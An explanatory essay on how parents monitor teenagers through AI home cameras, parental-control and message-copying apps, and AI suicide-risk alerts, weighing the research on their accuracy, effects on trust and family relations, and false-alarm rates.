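Suppose the girl starts coming home at five on Tuesdays instead of four. With an ordinary camera, her parents would find out only if they suspected something, picked a day and went through the clips. With searchable video, they can type a question. In Google's example, a user asks when a brother called Keith was at the front door and learns the time and that he was holding a package, "so you don't have to watch the footage to find out". With a Home Brief, the parents may learn that she was late without asking.

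Video is tedious to watch, which used to protect teenagers' privacy by accident. A daily summary removes that protection. It also sends parents information they haven't asked for, which Ur and colleagues' website was designed to avoid, and it is hard to reconcile with the Belgian teenagers' rule that parents may have access to a location map if they rarely look at it.

One adult's reaction suggests that written summaries can feel intrusive even to people who chose the cameras. A user quoted by Android Authority found Google's Home Brief fairly accurate but turned off the indoor cameras after the first day, because summaries of what the couple had been doing "seemed invasive". The couple had presumably got used to the cameras by then, but reading about themselves bothered them. Google lets customers exclude any camera from the summaries, so parents could leave out the living room but still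 include the front door. But only adult administrators of the home can use the AI camera features, so a 14-year-old cannot exclude a camera herself. She also cannot read what the software has written about her unless her parents show her.

An AI camera's written descriptions can be wrong and, unlike footage, can include people who were never there. *Unexpectedly, a deer briefly entered the family room*, an Ars Technica test from autumn 2025, found that Gemini reported dogs as deer and that correcting it helped only some of the time. The reviewer also warned of alerts saying "A person was seen in the family room" when the camera feed shows nobody. 9to5Google found that Gemini began calling a leaf blower a rake halfway through the job, and that such mistakes carried over into the Home Brief. It also cited a more serious example from The Verge, in which the software called a homeowner's shotgun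 a "garden tool".

For a family, the first kind of error is a false alarm and the last could be a missed case. A mother at work who reads a false report that somebody was in the family room may accuse her daughter of having a boy over. She could settle the matter in a few seconds by opening the clip, but the product's selling point is that she doesn't need to.

Google worked on these problems in December 2025, when it changed its face recognition to ignore blurry or partial shots and improved how the Home Brief describes people it can't identify, according to 9to5Google (2025). *Google's latest Gemini for Home update brings big improvements to voice assistant* (McNeal, 2026) reports that another update improved face and sound detection in June 2026. The 2025 mistakes are therefore poor evidence of how often the software errs today.

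A better indication comes from *OpenHome* (Wang, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark published by the camera maker Wyze. It tested AI models on 2,254 multiple-choice questions about 1,118 real clips from home cameras. The best model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, answered 81.2% correctly. Each question had four options, so if the model guessed at random whenever it didn't know the answer, it knew about 75% of the answers. Even the best model therefore misread a good deal of ordinary household video. The benchmark does not show how often a Home Brief is wrong, because its questions may be harder than "who came in?", it has no sound, and a camera on sale may run a different model.

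Parents can also misread an empty search result. If the girl came in through the back door, where there is no camera, the software has no event to find, and her parents could easily conclude that she didn't come home.

### Siblings and visiting friends

A hall camera films everyone who walks past, whereas parents can install a messaging monitor on just one child's phone. Parents who buy a camera because they are worried about their 14-year-old daughter will get the same record of her 17-year-old brother. According to Google's help page, a search for a familiar face returns every event in which the camera detected that face, including events with other people in them. A search for the brother therefore also returns footage of his sister when the two were filmed together. One of Google's suggested queries is "Who let the dogs out?", which parents with two children could use to find out which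 child did it.

Visiting friends have even less say over being recorded. *You, Me, and IoT* (2020), a study of how connected devices affect relationships, found that parents and children commonly had conflicts over feeling monitored. One participant said a doorbell camera gave their parents "a nice snapshot of my boyfriend" as he carried about ten pizzas into the house. With the newer software, the parents could label his face with his name and later ask when he had last been there.

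Ring leaves it to the camera's owner to seek consent for face recognition. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, asked whether the company would seek consent from anyone other than the owner before processing their faces. Ring (2025) pointed to an earlier answer that it reminds customers to follow any laws requiring consent. A 14-year-old's friends would have to rely on her parents to ask them or their own parents for consent. Ring does not offer face recognition in Illinois, Texas or Portland, Oregon, because of local laws.

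The company's statements about how long it keeps this data do not quite agree. Ring told the foundation that it removes an unnamed face if the person does not reappear within the customer's video storage period, which is between 30 and 180 days. Amazon (2025) gave the period as 30 days in a November letter to US senator Ed Markey. Under the first rule, Ring would keep the face of a friend who visits every week for as long as the visits continue. Amazon also told Markey that it keeps the data for a named face until the customer deletes it, while Ring's launch post says that unused profiles disappear after 30 days.

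Footage of a visit can also reach people outside the family. Mozilla Foundation's *Ring Doorbell Pro Privacy Review* says that switching on the AI features gives Ring explicit permission to process a customer's video, and that the company can share video with police without a warrant when it judges there is an emergency.

The closest research on teenagers visiting homes with cameras is about employees. *These cameras are just like the Eye of Sauron* (2026) reports interviews with domestic workers in Britain, who mostly described themselves as bystanders with little or no control over their privacy in their employers' smart homes. One nanny had worked in a house with a camera in her bedroom. Many of the workers also saw benefits, and one said that a house with more than 20 cameras felt "100% secure". A visiting teenager also lacks control over the cameras, but she can go home without losing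 wages.

### Outcomes that nobody has studied

No study appears to have measured how AI cameras affect teenagers' safety, how much they tell their parents, how much they and their parents trust each other, or whether they feel able to run their own lives. There is no published comparison of injuries, break-ins or calls for help among teenagers in homes with and without AI camera features, and no count of how often teenagers avoid the cameras. Nor has anyone studied how a searchable record affects relations between siblings, or whether friends stop visiting.

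AI cameras in the home could make teenagers more or less open with their parents. A girl who knows that her parents will read about her evening anyway might tell them about it first, or might see no point in telling them. Older research on disclosure gives some reason to worry about the second possibility.

The best case for a safety benefit comes from a different population, families with autistic children. In *Making Smart Homes Fit for Autistic Children* (2026), one caregiver had gone out while a child slept. When an alert showed that the child was awake and had left the bedroom, the caregiver spoke to the child through the device and drove home. The researchers call this "monitored independence", because the camera allowed the two to be apart for a while. Some families also set limits. One kept cameras out of the bedroom and bathroom, and temporarily turned one off when the child clearly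 objected. Most 14-year-olds can already stay at home alone and phone their parents if something goes wrong, so a camera adds less to their independence.

The system would also miss some of the dangers parents worry about. Gemini describes a scream only if something moving in view has already triggered a recording, so it would report nothing if the girl cried out upstairs while the hall was empty. SimpliSafe concedes that a teenager who knows where a camera is may find a way to avoid it. If she climbs out of a window to avoid it and leaves the window unlocked, the house becomes easier to burgle.

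## Apps that show parents a teenager's messages, browsing and screen time

An app on a teenager's phone can record what she reads, how long she spends on it and what she writes to her friends, whereas a camera in the hall films her only for the few seconds she takes to walk past. Companies sell most of this software as "parental controls", a label that covers anything from a bedtime lock to a copy of every message, so evidence that one kind works is not evidence that the others do.

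### Limits, filters, reports and copies

The parents of a 14-year-old girl could start with a limit that locks Instagram after an hour or the whole phone at 10 pm. She knows the rule as well as they do and notices the lock immediately, but her parents don't learn what she did before the lock.

A filter blocks websites or apps by category, such as pornography or gambling. A teenager sees it only when she tries to open a blocked page, and she may not know whether her parents are notified that she tried.

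An activity report gives the parents totals and lists, such as three hours on TikTok or the sites she visited on Sunday. Some apps show her the same figures and some don't. A full copy gives her parents the messages themselves. Copying changes nothing about the conversation on her screen, so she knows about it only if her parents have told her or the app displays a notice. (Alert-based monitoring, including AI alerts about suicide risk, falls somewhere between a report and a full copy.)

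*Surveillance Disguised as Protection*, a comparison of parental control apps, suggests that the apps that copy the most data are the hardest for a teenager to notice. Researchers in Austria and at University College London tested 20 Android apps from Google's store and 20 "sideloaded" apps, which parents download from the maker's own website. Seventeen of the store apps had safeguards against secret use, such as a permanent icon, periodic reminders or a dashboard the child could open. Only four store apps offered to monitor social media apps, while all 20 sideloaded apps heavily advertised that feature. The sideloaded apps also mostly lacked the safeguards.

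Few of these products give teenagers tools of their own. Wisniewski, Ghosh and colleagues sorted the features of 75 Android safety apps in *Parental Control vs. Teen Self-Regulation* (2017) and found that 89% of the features supported control by parents, while 11% helped teenagers manage their own behaviour.

### Forty studies with mixed results

Stoilova, Bulger and Livingstone (2023), in *Do parental control tools fulfil family expectations for child protection?*, reviewed the research on all these tools together. Their search returned 1,656 articles, and 40 studies met their criteria. Thirty of those reported outcomes, and some reported more than one kind:

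| Outcome | Studies | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Beneficial | 17 | Less exposure to pornography, less cyberbullying, better time management |
| No change | 12 | Same exposure to risk, or children bypassed the tool |
| Limiting | 6 | Less socialising online, lower digital skills |
| Adverse | 8 | Family conflict, distrust, less sense of privacy |

Most of the benefits are small, even though the count of seventeen against eight favours the tools. One European survey associated filters with less exposure to sexual content, but they accounted for less than 0.5% of the variation between children and had no effect in the United Kingdom. A Spanish survey found a very small association between software and less cyberbullying, and ordinary supervision by parents did better. At an Australian school, pupils saw much less pornography after the school introduced a control app, but the school had also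 begun teaching media literacy and punishing pupils more heavily for viewing pornography on its network, so the app's contribution is unknown.

Some of the null results are good news. An American survey found no sign that controls reduced what children did online, and a Spanish one found that children with controls felt as supported by their families as those without them. Results suggesting that controls limit children are harder to interpret. Russian children whose parents used controls had weaker digital skills, perhaps because they got less practice, but parents may also choose controls for children who are less capable online.

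Most of the adverse findings come from interviews and online comments, which show that conflict and distrust occur but not how often. The exception is a Latvian study that followed children over time. It found that parental controls predicted more compulsive internet use a year later, while family rules and a good relationship predicted less. The researchers blamed overly strict parenting.

Twenty of the 30 studies that Stoilova and colleagues reviewed were surveys, which cannot show cause and effect. They found only one study that compared children's experiences before and after their parents began using controls, and it showed no effect. They conclude that the evidence does not support claims that the tools work, although controls may help as part of a wider approach in which parents and children talk and set rules together. Their search ended in March 2021, so it missed newer products.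 The studies also rarely distinguished between kinds of tool, so a finding that controls reduced exposure to pornography does not show that reading a teenager's messages helps.

### Why monitored teenagers often look worse off

*A Matter of Control or Safety?* (Ghosh, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues, 2018) is one of the few studies to measure the monitoring of messages specifically. It surveyed 215 pairs of American parents and teenagers aged 13 to 17. Of the parents, 54% reported using software at least rarely to monitor their teenager's messages or apps. About 19% of the teenagers did not know whether their parents did this.

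The teenagers also rated, on a five-point scale, how often they had experienced harassment, sexual solicitation, breaches of their personal information or explicit content online in the past year. With each additional point, the odds that their parents monitored them doubled. Doubling the odds would raise a 50% chance of monitoring to 67%, for example. Trouble with peers had a similar association with monitoring. Parents who granted more autonomy were much less likely to monitor. With each additional point in parents' own ratings of the autonomy they granted, the odds fell to about a third of what they had been.

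Ghosh and colleagues found little evidence that the apps protect teenagers, and say current apps may do more harm than good. But their study was cross-sectional, and they think it more likely that bad experiences online prompt parents to start monitoring. A Spanish survey that Stoilova and colleagues describe makes this plausible, since nearly half of parents with children aged 6 to 9 said they would start using filters if their child were cyberbullied.

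Parents who reported more harassment were no more likely to monitor, which doesn't fit the explanation that parents installed the software because they knew about the harassment. They may have been reacting to vaguer signs, such as a daughter who seemed unhappy. Or a controlling style of parenting may lead to both monitoring and trouble. The survey cannot show which explanation is right. Stricter supervision was associated with less online victimisation, so the results do not count against firmness in general.

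The same difficulty affects Project MYST, a much-publicised survey that Meta, the owner of Instagram and Facebook, ran with the University of Chicago. It followed about 1,000 teenagers and their parents during the 2023–24 school year. Meta never published it, but lawyers for the state of New Mexico obtained it for a lawsuit against the company. According to the Albuquerque Journal's *Meta study*, the survey found "no link" between parental monitoring and how well teenagers could regulate their attention to social media. One in three of the teenagers reported compulsive use. Anna Lembke, a Stanford psychiatrist, told the jury that teenagers who spent a lot of time on the platforms were more likely to have parents trying to get them to stop.

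The American Bazaar, covering a separate trial in Los Angeles, wrote that the survey found supervision and controls had "little impact" on children's social media use. This is a stronger claim than "no link", because if heavy use prompts parents to step in, a survey could find no link even when the parents were reducing that use.

New Mexico was paying Lembke $1,000 an hour for time in court as an expert witness. In *Beyond the Headlines* (2026), Meta accuses opposing lawyers of citing its internal documents selectively. Because the survey is unpublished, other researchers cannot check either side's account. The Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google liable in March 2026 and awarded $6 million, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Its verdict concerned harm to one user and did not settle what parental supervision achieves.

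Other documents from American lawsuits suggest that some of the platforms' own tools are weak. KGI's *Measuring Risk* (2026), a report from a Georgetown University institute on Meta and TikTok, reports that new screen-time tools reduced use by no more than 5%. It also says Meta correctly predicted internally that 99% of teenagers would not use an optional reminder to take a break. In public, Meta cites a survey it commissioned in which 94% of American parents called Teen Accounts, Instagram's default protections for under-18s, helpful for parents. Both may be true, since parents can find a tool helpful even if it barely changes what their children do.

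### What children write in reviews

Children's reviews of control apps are mostly hostile. In *Safety vs. Surveillance*, a second 2018 study, Ghosh, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues went through 29,272 Google Play reviews and picked out 736 by children and teenagers aged 8 to 19, covering 37 apps. Of these, 76% gave one star. The average rating was 1.8 out of 5, compared with 3.7 for the remaining reviews, presumably by parents.

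Among the 581 unfavourable reviews, 35% complained that the app was too restrictive and 23% that it invaded their privacy. A further 14% complained that using it was bad parenting, often because they wanted their parents to talk to them instead. One teenager wrote that they and their father had "grown farther apart" since he installed the app. Another, aged 15, claimed to have bypassed an app in less than five minutes.

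Most of the 155 favourable reviews were about something other than surveillance. In nearly a quarter, reviewers said the app helped the child control a habit, usually spending too much time on the phone, and some teenagers had installed it themselves. Other reviewers liked being able to negotiate with their parents for more freedom. One child had found ways round a block on pornography but didn't use them because "I want my parents to trust me".

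The 76% figure doesn't show how many children dislike these apps, because children who don't mind an app have little reason to review it and 29% of the reviews were of a single app. The reviews are better evidence of why children object.

### Snooping and secrecy

If an app damages trust, a teenager may also tell her parents less, and most of what they know about her life comes from what she tells them. Baudat and Van Petegem note that teenagers may find even their parents' questions intrusive and respond by concealing more. Other research based on self-determination theory finds that teenagers tell their parents more, and do so more willingly, when they believe their parents support their autonomy.

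Researchers surveyed 448 American teenagers, aged about 13 at the start, in three yearly surveys beginning in 2009. Those who saw their parents' monitoring as intrusive became less likely to adopt their parents' values about unsupervised time. Teenagers who had not adopted those values disclosed less to both parents and hid more from them a year later. However, the link from intrusion through values to secrecy was not statistically significant when tested as a whole.

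These results fit the idea that snooping backfires, but they don't prove it, because the researchers measured whether teenagers felt that monitoring was intrusive. A teenager who already has something to hide may resent questions that another would barely notice.

Unlike a parent who pries in person, an app that copies messages will keep delivering a daughter's texts even if she stops confiding in her mother. But if she also moves some conversations elsewhere, her mother will no longer hear what her daughter used to tell her and will see only some of her messages.

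Hiding a monitoring app avoids a teenager's resentment only until she finds it. A hidden app also has no deterrent effect, because she doesn't know she is being monitored.

### Younger children and known dangers

Parents have a legal and moral duty to protect their children, and supporters of these apps can reasonably argue that this duty remains even when surveys show that teenagers dislike being monitored. A 10-year-old with a first phone has little experience of strangers online and a weaker claim to private messages than a 16-year-old. When parents know of a particular danger, such as an adult sending their child sexual messages, few people would object to them monitoring the child's phone.

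*Exploring the Impact of Perceived Parental Oversight on Problematic Smartphone Use* (Ho, Schulz and Chang, 2025) analysed a national survey of 1,673 people in Taiwan aged 10 to 18. Parental restriction was associated with less problematic phone use among 10- to 12-year-olds, but the association weakened with age. Those aged 16 to 18 did better when their parents encouraged them to manage their own use. Because this was a survey, the association with restriction may simply reflect that compliant children were easier to restrict. The study also concerned limits on internet access, so it supports limiting an 11-year-old's time online more than it supports reading her messages.

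American parents do not seem to reduce monitoring as teenagers get older. In the survey of 215 pairs, a 17-year-old was about as likely to be monitored with software as a 13-year-old with otherwise similar answers.

How well these tools work also depends on the type of danger. European Commission tests between 2013 and 2016, summarised by Stoilova and colleagues, found that filters blocked pornography better than other harmful content. They worked poorly in languages other than English and often blocked harmless pages. A filter also can't do much about a classmate's cruel message, which may contain no forbidden word. Medzerian (2026) reports in *Risks faced by teens online vary by platform, study shows* that the dangers differ between platforms. A tool that suits one app may therefore be of little use on another.

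The one study with a before-and-after comparison was of American girls who had been maltreated, which makes it particularly relevant to known dangers. When their parents actively helped keep them safe online, the girls were exposed to less sexual content, received fewer sexual solicitations and met fewer online contacts in person. Control software alone had no such effect. That software is now old, and an app that copies messages might reveal a predator whom a filter would miss. No study in the review tested whether parents can stop grooming by reading their teenagers' messages.

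The argument from duty is therefore strongest for limits and filters on young children's devices. When applied to reading messages, it depends on the parents' judgement about a particular danger. If a stranger has been contacting the girl, her parents could go through that conversation with her and monitor the account until the threat has passed. That danger would not justify copying everything she writes until she turns 18.

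The Digital Wellness Lab cites research suggesting that the software can also lower parents' stress. This would benefit parents, but it does not necessarily mean that their children are safer.

### Apps that hide on the phone

Parents who want full copies of social media messages will find few apps that provide them in Google's store and many outside it. *Surveillance Disguised as Protection* gives parents good reasons to avoid these outside, or "sideloaded", apps. Of the 20 sideloaded apps in the study, 17 disguised their names, often with names like "Settings" or "WiFi Service", so that a child looking through her phone would mistake them for part of the system. None of the store apps did this, because Google forbids it.

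Some of the sideloaded apps could switch on the phone's camera or microphone remotely, or record every key the child pressed. One, Hoverwatch, took a picture with the front camera each time somebody unlocked the phone. Twelve advertised that they could monitor dating apps such as Tinder, which only adults may use. Five had no features specifically for parenting, such as time limits or filters.

The apps' security was often poor, which may expose children's messages to the strangers their parents want to keep out. Seventeen apps instructed parents to turn off Google Play Protect, the phone's built-in scanner for harmful software, leaving the child's phone open to other attacks. Two sent sensitive data without encryption, and a third used a home-made method that attackers could break. For half of the apps, the privacy policy covered only the maker's website, not the app. In 2024, a breach at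 mSpy, one of the best-known products, exposed almost 2.4 million email addresses.

The researchers also checked the apps against a public list of technical signs of stalkerware, software that people use to spy on partners, and eight of the 20 matched. The list is imprecise because it does not separate stalkerware from apps with both legitimate and abusive uses, and it also flagged Life360. The other findings, which do not depend on the list, come from about half an hour of use per app on Android phones in 2024, so individual products may have improved since. Hidden apps of this kind are much less common on iPhones, where Apple tightly controls what people can install.

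The store apps performed much better on disguise and encryption but contained more tracking components, an average of 4.2 each compared with 1.8 in the other apps. At least 15 of the store apps used special permissions that make an app harder to remove, so a teenager may be able to see the monitoring but not stop it.

### Too many settings

Parents who avoid hidden apps can use the controls that social media companies build into their own services. Parent Zone, a British organisation that advises families about digital life, found 121 safety tools on eight platforms in 2023 and 747 in 2026, its chief executive reports in *More Tools, Less Control* (Shotbolt, 2026). A parent who spent one minute on each of the 747 tools would need more than 12 hours, not including time spent on the tools in games.

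The count somewhat overstates the work, because many more of the tools are now on by default and platforms have bundled some so that parents can activate several at once. But Shotbolt found no consistent definition of a parental control, and no way to tell when a company had last changed a tool. Parents who chose careful settings for a 13-year-old would have trouble knowing whether those settings still did the same thing a year later. *More than half of social media child safety features aren't working* (Duffy, 2026) also covers a report that found most of the tools did not work.

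In August 2026, Meta and 52 attorneys general proposed a settlement that would require stronger parental controls, subject to a court's approval, according to Psychiatric Times (2026). A critic writing for Techdirt objects that only parents could relax the new restrictions on teenagers, and that parents who did so would have to receive a great deal of information about their child's online contacts and activity. If the critic is right, parents who wanted to give a 16-year-old more freedom on Instagram would have to accept more surveillance of her.

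## AI alerts to parents about suicide risk

Teenagers often keep suicidal thoughts from their parents. *Exploring Parents' Immediate Reactions to Digital Suicide Risk Alerts* (Burke et al., 2025) cites studies in which 35% to 43% of young people who had harmed themselves or thought about suicide had never told their parents. The best argument for alert-based monitoring is that software might alert parents to something they would otherwise learn too late or never. Two popular monitoring apps, MMGuardian and Bark, sell such alerts, and Meta (2026) now sends some parents alerts about conversations with its chatbot.

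### What the apps scan and send

MMGuardian is an app that runs continuously on the child's phone. MMGuardian's *Child Safety Alerts* describes a proprietary AI model that checks text messages and supported social media apps for signs of suicidal thoughts, bullying, drugs, violence and grooming. The app also monitors web browsing and looks for nudity in stored images. On an iPhone, a separate program must back up the phone before the app can send message alerts, so an alert may arrive well after the child wrote the message.

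Bark covers texts, email, web searches, saved photos and more than 30 apps and platforms. According to Bark's *How does monitoring work?*, its software analyses whole conversations, which takes longer than looking for single words but is more likely to catch risky behaviour. Bark's founder, Brian Bason, writes in *An Open Letter About Why and How We Use AI at Bark* (2021) that a keyword search for "I hate my life" would flag both a child complaining about a burnt Pop-Tart and one who feels that nobody likes them, but only the second seems to have a serious problem.

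When Bark flags something, it sends the parent the category and a snippet of the conversation, but not the rest of the child's messages. Parents always receive alerts about suicide, though they can reduce those about matters such as swearing. SafeWise's *MMGuardian Parental Control App Review* notes that MMGuardian shows parents all of a child's texts. MMGuardian's alerts therefore point parents to particular messages among texts they can already read, and do little to protect the child's privacy.

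A snippet protects more of a teenager's privacy but can be hard to interpret. Zapal (2019) warns in *What to Do When You Get a Bark Alert* that Snapchat and Instagram remove some information, including names, before it reaches Bark. A mother may therefore not know whether her daughter or her daughter's friend wrote the frightening line.

Human reviewers can catch some of these mistakes. In Bark's *How Kids Talk About Suicide* (2018), the head of a team of more than 40 reviewers said that a staff member checked each alert about imminent danger and that a team leader then notified the parent. The reviewers had learned that "kms" (kill myself) is often a joke about homework. Bark (2026) still advertises manual review of severe cases in its product for schools.

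### What the companies' numbers mean

Burke and colleagues write that MMGuardian "has identified over 1.5 million cases of potential imminent suicide risk". By the end of 2024, it had scanned more than 5 billion messages and sent 14.5 million alerts of all kinds. In an entry for a Barcelona trade show, MMGuardian also claims to have saved "hundreds of children's lives", but offers no evidence.

The figure of 1.5 million shows that MMGuardian operates on a large scale and that many phones contain language its software treats as suicidal, but not how many alerts were correct, how many children in danger the software missed, or whether anybody got help. The number of children may also be much lower. Parents in Burke and colleagues' survey had received about 15 suicide alerts each, so if that were typical and every alert counted as a case, 1.5 million cases would involve about 100,000 children.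 The company could also raise the count by lowering its alert threshold, even if no more children were in danger.

Bark's best-known figure, that 64% of teens and 37% of tweens had been in a "self-harm/suicidal situation", has a similar weakness. According to Bark's full report for 2025, these are the shares of its users who received an alert because their child "engaged with or encountered" the subject, so a girl who reads a friend's message about self-harm could count. By comparison, about 20% of American high-school students report having seriously considered suicide, and 9% report an attempt. The children Bark monitors may be more troubled than average, but the breadth of the category probably explains much of the gap.

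Bark uses a much narrower category for emergencies. Bason wrote in 2021 that the company sent 85 alerts a day about "imminent suicidal situations", or about 31,000 a year. Both companies use the word "imminent" in their claims, but probably for different ranges of messages.

### What parents did after an alert

Burke and colleagues ran the first study of how parents react to these alerts. Between December 2022 and June 2023, MMGuardian invited parents who received a suicide alert to take an online survey, and the final sample included 217 parents. Their children were 14.3 years old on average, and 62% were girls. About 70% of the parents opened the alert within five minutes.

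For 32% of the parents (69), this was the first time they had learned that their child might be at risk of suicide or self-harm. Nineteen of those 69 had received an earlier suicide alert from the app, so presumably they had not believed it or thought it was about something else. The other parents already had some reason for concern. Around two-thirds of all the children were in mental health treatment at the time.

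Parents most often responded to an alert by telling the child they loved them, asking questions, acknowledging the child's feelings and helping them cope. About 76% asked directly about suicidal thoughts and 74% about self-harm. Nearly half limited the time their child spent alone. About a third searched the home for dangerous items and locked them away, which research supports as a way to prevent suicide. Few parents punished the child, ignored the alert or sought emergency help.

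Other responses were less promising. Nearly a third of the parents restricted the child's phone, and just under 10% cut the child's time with friends. Burke and colleagues point out that a teenager might see these limits as punishment for being suicidal and be less willing to tell her parents next time. Between 4% and 9% of parents, depending on the wording, reminded the child how good their life was or how much their parents had done for them.

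The parents were frightened, but they did not generally think their child was about to attempt suicide. They rated the risk of suicidal thoughts at 1.65 on average and the risk of an attempt at 0.77, on a scale from 0 to 4. They also blamed themselves. The thought "I am responsible" averaged 2.5, second only to "We'll get through this" at 2.92.

Of the 217 parents, 62% said the alert had a positive effect on the overall relationship, 35% said it had no effect, and 72% felt it had brought them closer to their child. But about a quarter said it had damaged the child's trust in them. Since at most six parents could have reported a negative effect on the relationship overall, nearly all of those who saw damage to trust still rated the overall effect as neutral or positive. A mother may feel closer to her daughter after learning what is wrong, while the daughter trusts her less because of how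 she found out.

### Who is missing from the survey

Of the 938 parents eligible for the survey, 421 enrolled and 290 completed most of the questions. The researchers then excluded 73 of those 290, a quarter, because those parents had felt no concern after reading the alert. This suited a study of how parents respond when they believe a child is at risk, but it means the results don't show what usually happens after an alert. Burke and colleagues acknowledge that the excluded parents may be more representative of parents who receive alerts.

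The effect on the main results could be large. If all 73 had said that the alert told them nothing new and made no difference to the relationship, the share who first learned of a risk would fall from 32% to 24%, and the share reporting a positive effect from 62% to 47%. Even these figures would leave out many unconcerned parents, because the screening questions had already excluded people who said the alert did not worry them.

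A parent's concern also does not show whether an alert was correct. A parent may worry about a joke, or dismiss a real warning because their child seems cheerful. MMGuardian deliberately makes its suicide alerts highly sensitive, so some are about slang, messages taken out of context or another child. The researchers had no access to the algorithm, and no peer-reviewed study has independently validated it or, as far as they know, any comparable system that monitors phones or school devices.

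The survey also included no teenagers. This matters most for the results about trust, since a teenager who feels betrayed may hide it, particularly after just learning that their parents can see their messages. Other research finds that many young people do not think such conversations with their parents go well. The parents who took part may also have been unusually interested in mental health. More than half had experienced suicidal thoughts, and 22% had attempted suicide.

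Parents had received about 15 earlier alerts on average, but some had received as many as 200. Burke and colleagues could not tell whether repeated alerts reflected greater danger, or whether they made parents more anxious or less responsive. Most parents answered the researchers' questions within days of the alert, too early to know whether their child would confide in them again.

### What the CDC study of Bark data measured

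Bark's strongest scientific credential is a study with the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), *Association of Online Risk Factors With Subsequent Youth Suicide-Related Behaviors* (Sumner, Ferguson and colleagues, 2021). The study used Bark's records from school email, documents and web browsing between July 2019 and May 2020. Four of the eleven authors, including Bason, worked for Bark.

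The study compared 227 students who had triggered a severe alert about suicide or self-harm with 1,135 who had not. The researchers matched each of the 227 with five students who attended the same school, joined the monitoring on the same day and used their accounts about as much. They then checked for eight kinds of earlier alert, such as bullying, depression, drugs and profanity. Students with five or more kinds had about 79 times the odds of a severe alert compared with students who had none (95% confidence interval 34 to 180). When the researchers analysed all eight kinds together, only depression, profanity and sexual content each still had a statistically significant link to severe alerts.

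The outcome in this study was itself a Bark alert. Trained reviewers confirmed that the student was writing about their own suicide attempt or self-harm, which makes the outcome better evidence than an unreviewed alert. But the researchers had no hospital records or other objective measure of what happened to the students. A student who attempted suicide without writing about it on a school account would not have been a case and could have been a control.

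The earlier alerts also came from Bark, which complicates the result further. A teenager who writes openly about their feelings in school documents is more likely to trigger both a depression alert and, later, a severe one than a quieter classmate in equal danger. The researchers adjusted for each student's amount of online activity but could not adjust for openness. The 79-fold difference in odds therefore shows that some Bark alerts are good at predicting others, not that they predict suicide attempts.

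In its marketing, Bark tells parents that Sumner and colleagues found an association between "suicidal ideation" and content such as violence and profanity. It does not mention that they used Bark's alerts to identify the suicidal students. The researchers themselves warn that the study cannot support causal claims.

### Why most alerts can be wrong

Sumner and colleagues also report that Bark's severe suicide alerts have a classification accuracy "above 95%". The share of alerts that are correct also depends on how many teenagers are in danger, as an example with illustrative figures shows. Parents could easily take the accuracy figure to mean that at least 95 of every 100 alerts are correct, which may not be true.

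Suppose an app monitors 10,000 teenagers, 100 of whom are at risk of suicide. If it catches 80% of those 100 and wrongly flags 2% of the other 9,900, it sends 80 correct alerts and 198 false alarms, and misses 20 at-risk teenagers. The positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are correct, is 80 / (80 + 198), or 29%. The app classifies 97.8% of the teenagers correctly, but an app that never sent alerts would classify 99% correctly.

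If *p* is the share of teenagers at risk, *s* the share of them the software correctly flags, and *f* the share of the others it wrongly flags, the positive predictive value is *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*). The next table varies only the number at risk.

| Teenagers at risk, out of 10,000 | Correct alerts | Missed cases | False alarms | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 2 | 200 | 4% |
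| 100 | 80 | 20 | 198 | 29% |
| 1,000 | 800 | 200 | 180 | 82% |

The same software can look excellent or useless depending on what "at risk" means. If it means having seriously considered suicide in the past year, about 2,000 of 10,000 American high-school students qualify, and most alerts could be correct. If it means that a teenager will attempt suicide this week, about 17 in 10,000 would qualify, assuming that the 9% who report an attempt in a year each made one attempt and that these were spread evenly. Claims about "imminent" risk refer to the second meaning, for which false alarms are hardest to avoid.

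The example's 2% false-alarm rate may also be too low. Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, pooled 53 studies of models that predict suicide or hospital treatment for self-harm. The models identified between 45% and 82% of cases and wrongly flagged 5% to 9% of other people. Between 6% and 17% of their warnings were correct, which the researchers judged too low for screening. At a 5% rate, there would be 495 false alarms among the example's 10,000 teenagers, and 14% of all alerts would be correct. However, most of these models used health records to predict later events. Software that reads a teenager's current messages has more immediate evidence, so it might do better.

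The closest independent evidence comes from research on what teenagers type on their phones. *Identifying suicide-related language in smartphone keyboard entries among high-risk adolescents* (2026) built a list of the words and phrases teenagers use about suicide and applied it to more than 6 million entries. The list identified suicide-related text better than large language models given only a few examples. But when people read the entries, they judged 14.5% to be a teenager's own genuine, current suicidal thoughts and 20.2% to be jokes or exaggeration. These teenagers were at elevated risk, so the genuine share might well be lower among teenagers in general. The study did not test Bark or MMGuardian.

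False alarms add up over time because an app checks every message a teenager types. *In their own words* (2026) studied five teenagers hospitalized during suicidal crises, who each typed about 21,000 entries over six months. If software wrongly flagged one entry in 10,000, a teenager who typed that much would trigger about two false alarms in that time.

In the same study, suicide-related language increased in the ten days before admission for four of the five teenagers, but not for the fifth. Similar language also appeared when the teenagers were not in crisis. Five cases are far too few to estimate how often an app would miss a danger, but they suggest that lowering the alert threshold would not solve the problem by itself.

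### False alarms against missed cases

A missed case can end in death, so parents might reasonably accept many false alarms to avoid missing one. In the first example, the app sends about five false alarms for every two correct alerts. These false alarms would do little harm if each parent responded with a calm question. Burke and colleagues say it is a mistake to fear that asking about suicide might cause suicidal thoughts. MMGuardian's *Suicide*, an advice page, says that an alert may be an error but still suggests that parents talk about what to do if the child or a friend ever feels suicidal. It also lists 988, the American crisis line. Bark (2026) has added conversation starters to its alerts and encourages parents not to judge.

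False alarms do more harm if parents take away the phone or if the alerts keep coming. A parent who has repeatedly been alerted to jokes about homework may not open the next alert promptly, so false alarms can cause a real danger to go unnoticed. Bason acknowledges that an alert about bullying could reveal a child's sexual identity to an unsupportive parent. He argues that the alerts are still worthwhile, partly because parents who use Bark typically stop checking the phone themselves.

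When parents stop looking through their daughter's messages and rely on an app's alerts instead, she may gain privacy, but a missed case becomes more dangerous. Her parents may take the absence of an alert as a sign that she is well, when it could also mean that she was using a friend's tablet or didn't write anything down.

Alerts can be difficult to classify. In a story from Bark's own marketing, a boy searched for a suicide prevention hotline to give to a struggling friend, and Bark alerted his parent, who was grateful for the conversation that followed. The alert was a false alarm about the boy but led to help for his friend. Another teenager might conclude that Bark will alert her parents if she looks up a hotline, and stop looking. None of these studies measured how often that happens.

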